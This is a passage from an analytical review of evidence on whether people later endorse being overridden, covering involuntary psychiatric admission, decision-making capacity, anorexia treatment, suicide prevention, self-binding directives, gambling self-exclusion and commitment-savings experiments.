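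Nyttingnes and colleagues also compared studies that interviewed patients during involuntary admission with studies that interviewed them afterwards. Negative accounts were equally common in both, and positive ones were only about 2.5% more common afterwards. The researchers say a marked difference would have tentatively supported the "thank you" theory. Its absence is weak evidence against the theory, because the comparison counts studies with any positive account rather than patients who approved. If approval rose from 40% to 60%, nearly every study of 19 patients would include an approving patient at both times, so the count would barely change. The two sets of studies also interviewed different people. Mixed accounts were more common afterwards, which may mean that some patients came to see more than one side.

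In *A qualitative meta-synthesis of service users' and carers' experiences of assessment*, Bartl, Stuart and colleagues (2024) examined 24 newer studies and found a similar pattern, with many reports of damage to patients' wellbeing and self-worth and fewer of relief at getting help.

### Why surveys and interviews disagree

This disagreement is older than any of the studies above. Edelsohn and Hiday mention a 1979 review by Weinstein in which surveys of psychiatric patients found mainly positive attitudes to hospital, while qualitative studies found negative ones.

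Some of the difference between survey and interview findings may come from who takes part and what researchers choose to publish. But the two methods also tend to ask about different things. In a survey, patients usually judge whether the decision was right or needed. In a long interview, they describe what happened to them, which may include a locked door, an injection or police in their home. Both accounts can be true. A contributor to England's 2018 review of its mental health law, whom Bartl and colleagues quote, could see why detention had been needed but not "why it was such a needlessly unpleasant experience".

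Surveys that ask patients about bad experiences find many of them, as we would expect if a survey's subject matters more than its method. *Coercion in psychiatric care* reports a Swedish study by Eriksson and Westrin in which 51% of committed patients and 38% of voluntary patients said at follow-up that they "had been violated as a person". In Edelsohn and Hiday's telephone survey in North Carolina, 54% of people called their time in hospital definitely necessary and 54% definitely helpful, but 46% called it definitely depressing, 41% called it definitely unpleasant, and 29% said it had been degrading.

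A high approval rate does not contradict the interviews, which do not show that patients think doctors should have left them alone. Defending an override by later endorsement requires evidence of approval, but judging how much harm the override did requires the interviews as well, since a patient can be harmed by a decision she agrees with.

### Need without gratitude

The same gap appears in individual patients. Gardner and colleagues suggested that "thank you" was a misleading name for the theory, because coerced patients showed little gratitude even when they accepted the need for hospital. They compared the experience to an ordeal inflicted by someone unjust or insensitive, after which a person may feel stronger but still owe no thanks. In their interpretation, patients object to the loss of dignity, which a good medical result does not restore. Gkolia and colleagues likewise found that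 perceived coercion stayed much the same for many patients, including some who had come to see hospital as necessary.

Anorexia may be an exception. The review *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* cites several papers in which young patients were grateful for compulsory treatment they had fought. This was especially true when they had good relationships with their carers and the treatment team and understood that the treatment was meant to keep them alive.

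People who have been ill for longer are less positive about their treatment. Over half of the participants in *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* had undergone formal compulsory treatment. They described inpatient care in mostly negative terms, though many conceded that it had been necessary, particularly to restore their nutrition. Outcomes may explain the difference, since papers about the recovery phase draw on patients for whom treatment worked, while a study of enduring illness draws mostly on those for whom it did not work for long. Stone expected thanks only for treatment that succeeded, and the evidence seems to support him on this small point.

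### Being heard

If patients resent how people treated them more than the decision itself, treating them better might change what they say later. *Procedural justice* is how much a person feels heard, taken seriously and fairly treated while the decision is made. Gardner and colleagues measured it by asking patients about fairness, being heard and satisfaction with treatment during the admission.

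In interviews with 157 newly admitted patients in Virginia and Pennsylvania, perceived coercion was most closely linked to legal status and to whether patients felt they had been respectfully included in a fair process. This helps explain why, as *Pathways to experienced coercion during psychiatric admission* notes, patients can feel highly coerced whatever their admission status.

Researchers in the west of Ireland interviewed 263 involuntary patients soon after admission and 155 of them again about three months after the detention ended. At the first interview, 42% said the admission had been necessary, and 65% said so at the second. Patients who felt fairly treated tended to be more satisfied with their care, with a correlation of 0.53 at the first interview and 0.69 at the second. Perceived coercion was more weakly correlated with satisfaction, at 0.31 and then 0.16. Satisfaction at follow-up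 was not significantly linked to the use of physical force, the length of detention, or whether an independent tribunal had reviewed the case.

Forced medication is linked to somewhat lower approval, though. In *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, which used EUNOMIA data from ten countries, 58% of patients medicated by force approved of their admission at three months, compared with 65% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for diagnosis, symptoms and country, but they found no such gap for seclusion or restraint. Most patients medicated by force still approved of their admission, and the seven-point gap is modest given how many patients remember forced medication with distress.

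The Irish correlations probably overstate the effect of fairness on satisfaction. The same person rates both on the same day, and one of the fairness questions is nearly a question about satisfaction. Satisfaction may also affect ratings of fairness, because someone who thinks the whole admission was a mistake is unlikely to call the process fair. Gkolia and colleagues found that patients who continued to deny the need for hospital reported less justice and more anger, which is consistent with either direction of influence. Gardner and colleagues raise the possibility that forceful and insensitive pressure turns some people against an admission they might otherwise have accepted, so that the people who override a refusal have sometimes helped cause it.

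A trial could separate these explanations. Randomly chosen wards would give patients more time to put their case and a proper account of the decision. Researchers would later ask patients on all wards, as separate questions, whether the admission had been needed, whether force had been right and whether the process had been fair. If only the fairness ratings improved, fairness would be worth having for its own sake but would not make the override more acceptable to patients. If patients also became more likely to say that force had been right, the result would be harder to interpret. They might be approving of the decision because they liked the people who made it. But overriding a refusal that somebody has listened to and answered is arguably different from overriding one that everybody ignored, so patients may not be mistaken in judging the two differently.

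## Whether regained capacity explains the change of mind

Some patients who approve of an admission have recovered, while others are as ill as when they refused it. If a refusal counts for less because the patient could not think clearly about treatment, an approval given in the same condition should count for less too. Researchers therefore need to assess patients' capacity to decide about treatment at each interview, as well as their views on the admission.

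*Decision-making capacity* is the ability to understand, appreciate and reason about a decision and to express a choice. Medical law generally requires doctors to respect a refusal from someone who has capacity, even an unwise one, although mental health laws often let psychiatrists detain such people if their illness creates enough risk. If a patient regains capacity and then approves of having been overridden, her approval has the same standing as a refusal that doctors would normally have to respect. It is also more likely to match her reflective preference, though a person can have capacity and still be upset or badly informed.

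### How clinicians assess capacity

Suppose a doctor recommends an antipsychotic drug. An assessor tells the patient about her illness, the drug's effects and risks, and what may happen without it. She shows understanding if she can explain this in her own words, and appreciation if she accepts that it applies to her. She shows reasoning if she can compare the consequences of taking the drug and refusing it. She must also be able to say what she chooses. A patient has understanding without appreciation if, for example, she can describe how the drug treats psychosis but thinks it is irrelevant to her because she believes her neighbours really are filming her.

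Assessors are supposed to judge how a patient decides, so one who refuses for coherent reasons should pass. Many use a structured interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment. Owen, Szmukler and colleagues (2013) explain in *Decision-making capacity for treatment in psychiatric and medical in-patients* that the interview gives no total score and is not designed to produce a pass or fail by itself, so a clinician must make the final judgement. Clinicians who use the interview agree well with one another, but they could still share a bias, such as finding it easier to recognise good reasoning in a patient who agrees with them.

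### 83% against 41%

The best evidence on capacity and later approval comes from three wards at the Maudsley Hospital in London. In *Mental capacity, diagnosis and insight in psychiatric in-patients*, Owen, David and colleagues (2009) assessed 200 of 350 consecutive admissions and judged that 115 lacked the capacity to make the main decision about their treatment. The team re-interviewed 94 of these patients at discharge or after a month, whichever came first. They reassessed each patient's capacity, then asked whether "the right decisions" had been taken on the patient's behalf.

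Of the 94 patients, 35 had regained capacity, and 29 of these (83%) said yes. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 66% to 93%, because the group is small. Of the 59 who had not regained capacity, only 49 could answer the question, and 20 of those (41%) said yes.

Among all the Maudsley patients who answered, 58% approved, close to the rate European researchers found among involuntary patients after a month. The 83% is higher because it covers only those who had recovered enough to decide. About two in five of the patients who approved still lacked capacity, and a survey that didn't assess capacity would have counted their approval like anyone else's.

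Some of the 35 had entered hospital without a legal order. The 21 whom doctors had admitted under the Mental Health Act are more relevant here, and the researchers also asked them whether they agreed with four statements.

| Involuntary patients who agreed that doctors | Regained capacity | Had not regained capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Decided for them when they needed it | 19 of 21 (90%) | 14 of 31 (45%) |
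| Made the right decisions for them | 17 of 21 (81%) | 12 of 31 (39%) |
| Decided when the patient was able to decide | 4 of 20 (20%) | 21 of 31 (68%) |
| Made decisions the patient wished they had not made | 4 of 20 (20%) | 19 of 32 (59%) |

The first two statements treat need and rightness separately, and support for both was high among patients who had regained capacity. But 17 out of 21 is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 95%. Also, some of the 21 may never have objected.

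Many of the patients had a reason to please the staff, because they were still in hospital or about to leave. The interviewer stressed that he was independent and that their answers would not affect their care, but this may not have convinced everyone. The researchers point out that pride could have the opposite effect, since a patient who has argued with the staff for weeks may find it hard to admit that the doctors were right.

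The sample also leaves out many of the strongest objectors. Of the 150 patients the researchers did not assess at admission, 84 refused the interview, and the unassessed patients were generally less cooperative with treatment. Most of the assessed patients who lacked capacity did not regain it within a month. Some presumably regained it later, but the study does not cover their views at that point. Patients who recover within four weeks may be those for whom treatment works best, and who therefore have the most reason to approve of it.

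The 83% figure is therefore the wrong forecast for a doctor deciding whether to override a patient who lacks capacity, because it applies only if the patient regains capacity, which the doctor cannot know in advance. Of the 94 patients, 29 (31%) had both regained capacity and approved by the second interview.

### Whether agreeing counts as capacity

Capacity and approval might be correlated only because assessors treat agreement as a sign of capacity. The interviewer assessed capacity before asking whether the patient approved of her admission, so that her answer could not influence the assessment. But it is hard to discuss a patient's illness and treatment at length without learning what she thinks of them.

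A few errors in assessing capacity could account for much of the gap. Suppose the interviewer wrongly credited five approving patients with capacity and wrongly denied it to five who did not approve. Correcting those ten errors among 84 people would lower approval to 69% in the group with capacity (24 of 35) and raise it to 51% in the group without it (25 of 49). The gap would remain, but it would be less than half as large.

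Owen and colleagues have some evidence against a bias this strong. Their scale of patients' insight into their illness measured awareness of being ill, recognition of symptoms as abnormal, and compliance with treatment. If assessors had mistaken compliance for capacity, compliance should have predicted the capacity judgement best. When the researchers compared pairs of patients with psychotic or bipolar disorders, one with capacity and one without, the patient with capacity scored higher on recognising symptoms 93% of the time, on awareness of illness 91% of the time, and on compliance 86% of the time. These differences could be due to chance, but compliance was evidently not the best predictor.

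This reduces the worry but doesn't remove it. Compliance still predicted capacity well, and a patient who comes to recognise her symptoms as illness has already accepted most of the doctor's case for treating her. In the American interviews with refusers, too, most of those who changed their minds had believed from the start that they were mentally ill.

Insight is still more than obedience. If a woman's neighbours are not filming her, she has learned something when she stops believing that they are. But when the diagnosis is wrong or doubtful, a patient who correctly disputes it may seem to lack both insight and capacity.

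### Seeing illness in someone else

A patient may accept that people in a certain state need help and still not see that she was in that state. *Involuntary hospitalization for treatment purpose; an act of caregiving?* (Linstow and Urfer-Parnas, 2023) explored this directly in two-part interviews with nine Danish patients with schizophrenia, none of whom thought their admission wholly necessary. The interviewer first asked for the patient's own account, knowing nothing about the patient. The interviewer then read the hospital chart and presented the patient with other people's descriptions and an invented case that resembled the patient's own.

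One woman who had locked herself out and stood barefoot in the cold said there had been no problem, because she was doing a qigong exercise. When the interviewer asked about a stranger standing barefoot outside in February, she said she would probably offer to help. Another woman had once called the police because somebody outside her door was berating herself. She agreed that calling them would be reasonable if she behaved that way, then added, "but I don't act like that".

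These answers look like a failure of appreciation. The women accept the general rule but exempt themselves, which may be why neither endorsed her admission. But one man denied having kicked his neighbours' doors, and a woman who admitted shouting and kicking a door did not think this justified locking her up. Someone can also offer to help a barefoot stranger without believing that doctors should detain her. The researchers did not assess capacity, so these patients could have had it and still rejected the admission.

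One of the nine was satisfied with her admission and would not have opposed another, though she believed she had been well throughout and had not needed treatment. She had liked being in hospital without endorsing the decision to override her choice.

### Whether treatment produces both

Even if assessors judged capacity perfectly, regaining it might not be what leads patients to approve. Successful treatment could restore capacity and separately give patients a reason to be pleased with the doctors. The Maudsley patients who had not regained capacity were largely people whom a month of treatment had not helped enough, so they had some reason to think poorly of it. Comparing 83% with 41% therefore partly compares patients whose treatment had worked with patients whose treatment had not.

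*Involuntary Schizophrenia Patients Do as Well as Voluntary Ones*, in Psychiatric News, reports that a study led by the psychiatrist Tilman Steinert found short-term hospital treatment with antipsychotic drugs effective even in patients who were convinced it was wrong for them. A patient can therefore improve before she changes her mind, which is the order we would expect if improvement caused the change.

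An older American result also suggests that improvement accounts for much of the approval. When Kane and colleagues interviewed patients whose doctors judged them 80% improved, 69% thought it fortunate that they had been detained. The Maudsley researchers note that their figure of 83% is higher, and suggest that regained capacity may be linked to more approval than clinical improvement is. They may be right, but 69% lies within the confidence interval for the 83%, and the two groups answered different questions in different countries.

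What a patient's approval can prove depends on why she changed her mind. If she can now see that she was ill, she is correcting the judgement behind her refusal, but if she approves because the treatment worked, she is praising the result, as a gambler may praise a bet after winning it. The result still matters, since a doctor needs to know whether treatment is likely to work. But approval from patients who recovered is weak evidence of whether it was right to impose the same treatment on those who gained nothing from it.

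To separate the effect of regained capacity from that of improved symptoms, researchers would have to compare patients whose symptoms had improved equally but only some of whom had regained capacity. If those with capacity approved more often, improved symptoms alone could not explain the difference. The Maudsley sample is probably too small for this comparison, since only six patients regained capacity and did not express approval. Surveys of approval should record both symptoms and capacity.

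### When illness changes what a person values

Capacity is harder to assess when an illness leaves a person's reasoning intact but changes what she cares about. Owen and colleagues describe a woman who correctly said that depression was causing her low mood. She got full marks for that answer on the insight scale, but she experienced the illness as a deserved punishment, so treating it made no sense to her. The researchers judged that she lacked capacity, though a more superficial interview might have missed the problem.

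Eating disorders often pose this difficulty. A patient with anorexia may know that she could die, accept that the warning applies to her, and reason consistently from the belief that gaining weight would be worse than dying. She could appear to have all four abilities. An assessor who says she lacks capacity may have to argue that the illness has distorted her values, which comes close to judging the choice itself.

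In *Perceived Coercion and Change in Perceived Need for Admission*, Guarda and colleagues (2007) measured how quickly such patients can change their minds. They asked 139 people on an American eating disorder programme whether they needed to be in hospital, first at admission and again two weeks later. Of the 46 who did not say at admission that they needed it, 20 (43%) said so two weeks later. The rate was 41% in anorexia (14 of 34) and 50% in bulimia (6 of 12), but the groups were too small to show whether the rates differed between the two conditions.

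Few of these changes are clear endorsements of an override. All the adults had entered hospital voluntarily, though often under heavy pressure from families or doctors. The patients under 18 were the closest to being overruled, since their parents had admitted them. Among patients who had not accepted the need for hospital, only 3 of the 16 under 18 changed their minds, compared with 17 of the 30 adults. The researchers also counted the neutral midpoint of a five-point scale as not accepting the need, so some of the 20 who changed their minds may have moved only from undecided to mildly in favour.

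Random error alone probably does not explain the shift, because it should not raise the whole group's average rating, which went from 3.9 to 4.1. But more than half of the 299 eligible patients were missing from the analysis, and they had shorter stays on average, so people who left early because they still objected may be underrepresented. As in the general psychiatric interviews, the patients felt just as coerced at the second interview as at the first.

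To explain the change of mind, Guarda and colleagues mention encouragement from other patients, a growing sense of mastery, and the possibility that two weeks of regular meals reversed some of the mental effects of starvation. They did not measure capacity. Clausen (2020) suggests in a review, *Perspectives on Involuntary Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, that changes of this kind could reflect better decision-making capacity, but also that patients may be giving up their resistance. Patients could give the same questionnaire answer in either case.

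### Accepting treatment and remaining distressed

Interviews show more clearly what patients are accepting. For *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010) interviewed 29 young women in England with current or recent anorexia. All thought compulsion was right when needed to save a life. One who had refused treatment while very ill now hated to think that "just because I said 'no' I would have been left". But most did not support legal compulsion merely to treat the disorder, because they thought lasting recovery needed the patient's cooperation.

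This agreement is about a general rule. Only two of the women had ever been under a compulsory treatment order, although 15 described losing some freedom of choice about treatment. How they felt about that loss depended heavily on whether they trusted the people making the decisions. Many said that anorexia changes a person's values and can feel like part of her identity. If so, a woman who is grateful after recovery judges her treatment by different values from the ones she had when she refused it.

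It might help to ask what she valued before she became ill. If she wanted to live and finish school then, and wants this again after treatment, her approval looks like a return to her own view. But it will often be impossible to check this. The 20 Finnish patients in *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* had fallen ill at an average age of 12, when few people have settled views about how to live.

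Patients who are repeatedly treated by force can later see it as necessary and still be badly hurt by it. *Living and leaving a life of coercion* (Mac Donald, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with seven Danish women who had each had between five and more than a hundred episodes of involuntary treatment, including tube feeding and physical restraint. One said that during it, "You feel like a hunted animal". Looking back, the women generally saw the treatment as at least partly necessary or helpful, yet most described lasting effects close to symptoms of trauma, such as dreams about the treatment or a fear of being touched.

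Some of these women also had conflicting wishes at the time. They described anorexia as forcing them to starve or exercise, and said that tube feeding relieved them of responsibility for eating. One felt allowed to eat only when she was compelled to. Her refusal was real but did not reflect everything she wanted, so her later acceptance may not have been much of a reversal. Compulsion also carried a danger, because some patients came to rely on it to eat.

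A patient can be grateful for the effects of involuntary treatment without endorsing it. One of the Finnish patients was grateful that it had improved her physical state, but called both experiences awful and hoped, in a way, that they had never happened.

People who argue for forcing treatment on young people with anorexia often appeal to later gratitude, but there is little evidence for it. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* found only three empirical studies among 40 papers on the subject. The small interview studies show that some patients later accept having been forced into treatment, and that this acceptance can coexist with lasting distress, but they can't show how common either is.

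### People stopped from suicide

The case for overriding a refusal seems strongest when the alternative is death. In 1978 Richard Seiden published a follow-up of 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge. After an average of 26 years, 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. This is good evidence that most people in such a crisis do not later die by suicide, and it counts against the belief that stopping someone only postpones the death.

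People who have already made an attempt may be at higher risk. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* followed 98 people for 37 years after an attempt in 1963. Thirteen died by suicide, 35 died of natural causes and 44 were still alive. The share who were alive or had died of natural causes, which is Seiden's measure, was 81%, compared with 94% in his study. The gap does not show what difference being stopped made, because the follow-up was longer than Seiden's and the people were different. Some of the people removed from the bridge might also have walked away unaided.

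Both studies counted deaths and did not record how people felt about having been stopped. Someone who lives another 26 years may be glad of it, may regret it, or may rarely think about it. Even someone who later dies by suicide may have been glad of the years in between. Survival shows that the person's immediate choice did not last, or at least that she did not carry it out later, but it does not show that she came to endorse the override.

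One man who survived a jump from the bridge now describes it as an impulsive act that a barrier would have prevented. His account suggests why a barrier might have been welcome, but those who died can't be asked, and survivors who speak publicly are unlikely to be typical because those who still regret surviving have less reason to campaign for barriers.

People can also be glad to be alive without approving of how they were stopped. A woman might be grateful to the stranger who talked her away from the edge but angry at the police who then handcuffed her, or at the hospital that held her for a week. A barrier would have overridden the same choice without anyone touching her. Researchers would need to ask about each step separately and early, because only 44 of the original 98 people were still alive at the end of the 37-year study.

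## Being held to one's own earlier plan

Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder, while she is well, signs an instruction telling doctors to treat her in her next manic episode even if she refuses. Months later she becomes manic and refuses treatment. If the doctors treat her, they override her immediate choice but follow her earlier instruction. *Self-binding* means arranging in advance to be held to a plan even if one later objects.

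The doctors now have contradictory instructions from the same woman. The latest instruction usually takes precedence, because people are entitled to change their minds. But she signed the plan to guard against this change of mind, so always following the latest instruction would make the plan worthless. Always following the plan would be no better, because she may not have foreseen what would happen. Uhl (2010), in *Do Self-Committers Mind Commitment by Others?*, mentions this problem, which other economists had raised: the ropes that keep Ulysses from the Sirens also leave him helpless if a storm blows up. The woman's judgment after she recovers can help decide between her plan and her refusal, because by then she knows how the episode went and what the doctors did.

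However, she is well both when she signs the plan and when she looks back, so the two judgements may agree only because she is in the same state both times. Her approval counts for more if it draws on something she learned in between, such as how quickly the treatment worked. Because bipolar disorder tends to recur, her judgement of one episode can also shape her plan for the next. Her doctors can then base their forecast on her own experience as well as on what other patients said.

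Philosophers call this kind of enforcement *weak paternalism*. In Gerald Dworkin's definition, which Uhl uses, a weak paternalist interferes with the means people choose if those means are likely to defeat the people's own ends, but does not interfere with the ends. This definition is easy to apply to somebody who wants to get up early but keeps switching off the alarm. It is harder to apply to mania, because a patient who is giving away her savings may have lost sight of what she wants or may want something else for now.

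### Early mornings in Jena

Uhl tested whether people who bind themselves mind when somebody else binds them, using the problem of getting up in the morning. In early 2010, 190 students at the University of Jena in Germany each chose a time to return to the laboratory the next morning. Arriving between 6.00 and 6.15 paid €17.50, and each later slot paid €1.50 less, down to €4.00 for the last. The students then chose whether to keep the freedom to come late. A student who had picked 7.00 but turned up at 7.20 would get €10.00 instead of €11.50 if they had kept that freedom, and nothing if they had given it up.

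Each student also made this choice for a partner, without knowing what the partner preferred. Whoever made the choice started with €5.00, and the partner could respond by spending up to 50 cents to raise or lower that sum by as much as €2.50. Students set these rewards or penalties in advance, once for a partner who bound them and once for a partner who left them free.

Uhl left out two students who had picked the last slot, since they could not come any later. Of the other 188, 55 bound themselves to their slot and 133 kept the option of coming later.

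| | Average reward for a partner who bound them | Average reward for a partner who left them free |
|---|---|---|
| Students who bound themselves | €0.49 | €0.64 |
| Students who kept their freedom | −€0.06 | €1.12 |

The students who had bound themselves neither minded nor preferred having a partner bind them. The 15-cent gap in their rewards could easily be due to chance. When they chose for somebody else, only 26 of the 55 imposed the commitment. Uhl thinks they were torn between the benefits of being bound and a norm against interfering with other people.

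The students' rewards may also have been lukewarm because the partner was guessing what they wanted. Someone who happens to impose the restriction you wanted has partly been lucky, and may seem to deserve less than someone who enforces a plan because you asked them to. Uhl's result therefore probably understates how people feel about having their own request carried out. It also doesn't show how the students felt afterwards, because they set the rewards the day before they had to get out of bed.

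### Lunch in Warsaw

Krawczyk and Woźny, in *An experiment on temptation and attitude towards paternalism*, found more support for restriction. They offered 199 people in Warsaw a free lunch, either a burger or a turkey dish. In an earlier survey, people had rated the turkey healthier and the burger more tempting. Each participant decided whether somebody else would get the burger, the turkey or a free choice. For each of these three decisions, participants also chose how much of 5 zloty (about €1) to give a person who made that decision for them. The researchers tripled the amount given.

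About 21% of participants asked to commit in advance to a dish for a future session. On average, these people gave 0.6 zloty more for a restricted lunch than for a free choice, while the others gave 0.14 zloty less. The comparison is somewhat biased toward restriction, because the researchers used whichever of the two restricted lunches each person rewarded more. Also, a person who simply prefers turkey loses nothing by being served it.

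Krawczyk and Woźny take their results as support for a theory in which temptation has a cost even for people who resist it. The theory gives each dish a value *u* for the person's considered goals and a value *v* for its pull at the moment. The value of a menu is then

highest (*u* + *v*) on the menu − highest *v* on the menu.

Suppose the turkey has *u* = 10 and *v* = 0, and the burger has *u* = 6 and *v* = 3. Offered both, the person picks the turkey (a combined 10 against 9), but the menu is worth only 10 − 3 = 7 because resisting the burger takes away 3. A menu with only the turkey is worth 10. If this model is right, some people welcome a restriction when it applies, so the restriction doesn't override what they want at that moment.

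### Judging by how it turned out

*Paternalism with hindsight* (Kataria, Levati and Uhl, 2014) comes closest to measuring whether people later endorse a restriction. In the experiment, one person could restrict another's options, which Krawczyk and Woźny describe as a menu of monetary gambles. The second person could reward or punish the first after learning the outcome. On average, people punished the restriction only if it had left them worse off, and they sometimes rewarded it if it had left them better off. This remained true after the researchers controlled for whether people thought the restriction was well meant.

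Judging decisions by their results is reasonable over many cases but unreliable in a single case. Suppose somebody stops you from taking a gamble with a 70% chance of winning €20, and you get a guaranteed €5 instead. The gamble was worth €14 on average, so stopping you was a mistake. But there was a 30% chance that it would have paid nothing. In that case you are €5 better off for having been stopped, and if asked only about that occasion, you may approve of a bad decision.

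These findings may not carry over well to serious coercion. In the experiments, a good outcome was enough to remove people's anger, but psychiatric patients who came to accept that they had needed hospital still felt coerced and showed little gratitude. One reason is that restricting a gamble can at most cost someone money, while being held down does a person some harm even if the treatment works. The laboratory results are more useful for showing that approval depends on outcomes than for predicting how many people will forgive the use of force.

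In a large American experiment reported in *Paternalistic Interventions*, Bartling and Srinivasan found that people wanted more help avoiding mistakes when they had the right to refuse it, and preferred information to restrictions. Self-binding requires people to accept a restriction and give up the right to refuse it later, so general support for paternalism is a poor guide to how many would sign a self-binding agreement.

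### Directives for bipolar disorder

A *self-binding directive*, sometimes called a Ulysses contract, is a document in which a patient consents in advance to involuntary admission or treatment in a future crisis. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, it differs from an ordinary advance directive because the patient cannot revoke it in the circumstances it was written for. Dutch law explicitly provides for these directives. German law makes advance directives binding in mental healthcare but has no specific provision for self-binding.

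Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list. Respondents said whether they thought it was a good idea for people to be able to state that their advance care plan should stand even if they disagreed with it during an episode. Of 932 people with bipolar disorder, 77% said yes, 13% were neutral and 10% said no. The researchers then examined the reasons given by 565 of them, 82% of whom were in favour.

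Nearly nine in ten supporters gave as a reason that illness distorts their thinking. One, who had once been detained and now agreed with being overruled, wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." Fewer supporters mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or staying safe (13%), or gains in control and autonomy (8%). One who already had such an arrangement wrote, "I give mental health staff permission to section me if needed", and felt that this gave them back power.

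Of the 65 people who rejected the idea, half had practical worries, such as a plan going out of date. Forty per cent said that their thinking during an episode could still be valid, and the same share objected on grounds such as human rights. One enjoyed being manic, found it productive, and expected a psychiatrist to press for a plan that treated it as destructive. Another had a controlling family and feared being committed to a plan forever. A few worried instead that an old plan might stop doctors from giving treatment the patient now needed. The survey question allowed for this, since an advance care plan can refuse hospital as well as request it. Some supporters may therefore have wanted their wishes followed, whatever they were, rather than forced treatment in particular.

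Of the 193 respondents who had been detained at least once, 165 (85%) supported self-binding, compared with 298 of the other 372 (80%). This is encouraging because they knew something of what they would be agreeing to. But only about 6% of the mailing list completed the survey, and the people most hurt by detention may have been less likely to join the list or to answer. The question also began by saying that some people thought the idea was good, which may have raised the figures slightly.

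The hardest practical problem is timing. A directive is most useful early in an episode, before the patient has spent the money or lost her job, but she may still have the capacity to refuse then. Only 12 survey respondents raised this worry. Gergel and colleagues infer that most patients expect a clear shift into a state in which they cannot decide. It may feel that way looking back, but brief survey answers leave out a great deal, and one respondent described sometimes being unwell but still perfectly able to decide.

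All these people were judging the idea in advance, even if many had past episodes in mind. To learn whether patients endorse being held to a directive, researchers would have to follow people who signed one, refused treatment during an episode and received it anyway.

### Gamblers who ban themselves

Many gamblers also ask a casino or betting site to turn them away for a set period or permanently, which is called *self-exclusion*. Turner, Shi and colleagues (2021) say in *Efficacy of a Voluntary Self-exclusion Reinstatement Tutorial for Problem Gamblers* that this is often a person's first serious attempt to control their gambling.

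Self-exclusion schemes have to decide what to do when someone wants to end a ban early. *Self-exclusion from gambling* describes the rules in the Australian state of Victoria, where gamblers can ban themselves for 6, 12, 18 or 24 months. Nobody can end a ban in the first six months. After that, the gambler must attend another interview, show written evidence of counselling about the decision, and sign a deed. The scheme thus gives some weight to the gambler's new request, but only if the gambler still wants to return after several months and a conversation with a counsellor, which is unlikely if the request came from a craving.

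Gamblers disagree about how long a ban should last, and sometimes change their minds within one interview. In the German study *‘We are not the ones to blame’*, two men, Carl and Rainer, first favoured one year, because a shorter ban is easier to sign up to, and then argued for an unlimited one. Carl said he would "certainly not yet be healed" after a year, but he wanted the ban to be reversible at some point. Rainer said that whenever he wanted to stop he was "very radical" and might have banned himself for life. His remark is a reason not to assume that people always make their plans calmly. A gambler who has just lost a month's wages may be no calmer when he signs the ban than when he later asks to end it.

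Many gamblers get round their self-imposed bans. A review, *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, reports that about a third of people in one multi-venue scheme gambled at a venue that was supposed to exclude them. In *Exploring the Users’ Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder*, users of Sweden's national scheme described weaker urges and better lives, but also breaches through unlicensed sites. Another review, *Prevention and Harm Reduction Interventions for Adult Gambling at the Local Level*, found the evidence on gambling behaviour inconclusive, though self-excluders generally reported benefits.

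Gamblers who breach a self-imposed ban may still support the ban afterwards. One man interviewed for *How structural changes in online gambling are shaping the contemporary experiences* had tried three-month breaks from individual betting companies and was soon gambling with another. He concluded that "you've got to self-exclude permanently". Researchers who counted his behaviour as a rejection of self-binding would record the opposite of his opinion.

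### Commitments that backfire

People can also choose a plan that harms them. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) offered 423 people in low-income areas of the Philippines a savings account with fixed weekly or fortnightly deposits. Customers chose a savings target and a penalty, payable to charity, for falling three deposits behind. By the date people had set for reaching their targets, those offered the account had saved an average of 429 pesos more at the bank than a comparison group, or about three days' wages.

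Only 114 people opened the account, and 63 of them (55%) defaulted. Most defaulters lost 150 to 300 pesos, around a day's wage, and had saved little or nothing. Bad luck explains few of these defaults. Emergencies such as illness or job loss hit about 2.8% of people in the area each week, so they should have kept about three of the 114 customers from paying the first instalment, but 35 made no deposit after opening the account.

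John's explanation is that people knew they had trouble saving but underestimated how much. Suppose skipping the deposits is worth 250 pesos to a customer when they are due. A penalty of 400 pesos would make her save, so she would never have to pay it. With a penalty of 150 pesos, she would skip the deposits, pay the penalty and still have no savings, leaving her worse off than if she had made no commitment. At least half of the customers chose 150 pesos, the smallest penalty anyone chose. People who seemed more aware of their weakness were less likely to open the account, but those who did set higher penalties and defaulted less.

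Failure is common in other schemes too. John compares how many people kept the commitments they had chosen.

| Commitment | Share who kept it | What the others lost |
|---|---|---|
| Make regular savings deposits | 45% | A penalty, usually 150–300 pesos |
| Pass a nicotine test after six months | 34% | The savings they had put down |
| Lose weight, with a bet on the result | 20% | Their stake, $143 on average |
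| Never go 14 days without visiting the gym | 63% | Their stake, $58 on average |
| Arrive sober to collect a payment | 63% | Part of that day's payment |

As John points out, someone who misses a target may still have gained from trying. *Alcohol and Self-Control* (Schilbach, 2019) reports the experiment with sobriety payments, which ran for three weeks with 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in India. Most of the drivers gave up money to have an incentive to stay sober. The incentives reduced daytime drinking but did not reduce overall drinking or raise earnings. They still increased savings by 50%, even though many drivers did not stay sober every day.

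The Philippine savers' later choices also suggest how they judged their plans. About two thirds of the 51 who completed their plans ordered another contract, which took considerable paperwork but did not yet bind them financially. That is about 30% of everyone who opened an account, not counting any defaulters who also wanted another. John sees the response to this second offer as further evidence that a significant share of customers had signed up by mistake.

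People sometimes make the opposite mistake and bind themselves when they don't need to. In *Pessimism and Overcommitment*, Ek and Samahita (2019) gave people a tedious task and asked what they would pay to remove the option of surfing the internet. Some who wanted it removed had to work with the internet available anyway, so the researchers could see how they coped. Ek and Samahita found that people wanted more commitment than they needed.

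### Old plans and bad plans

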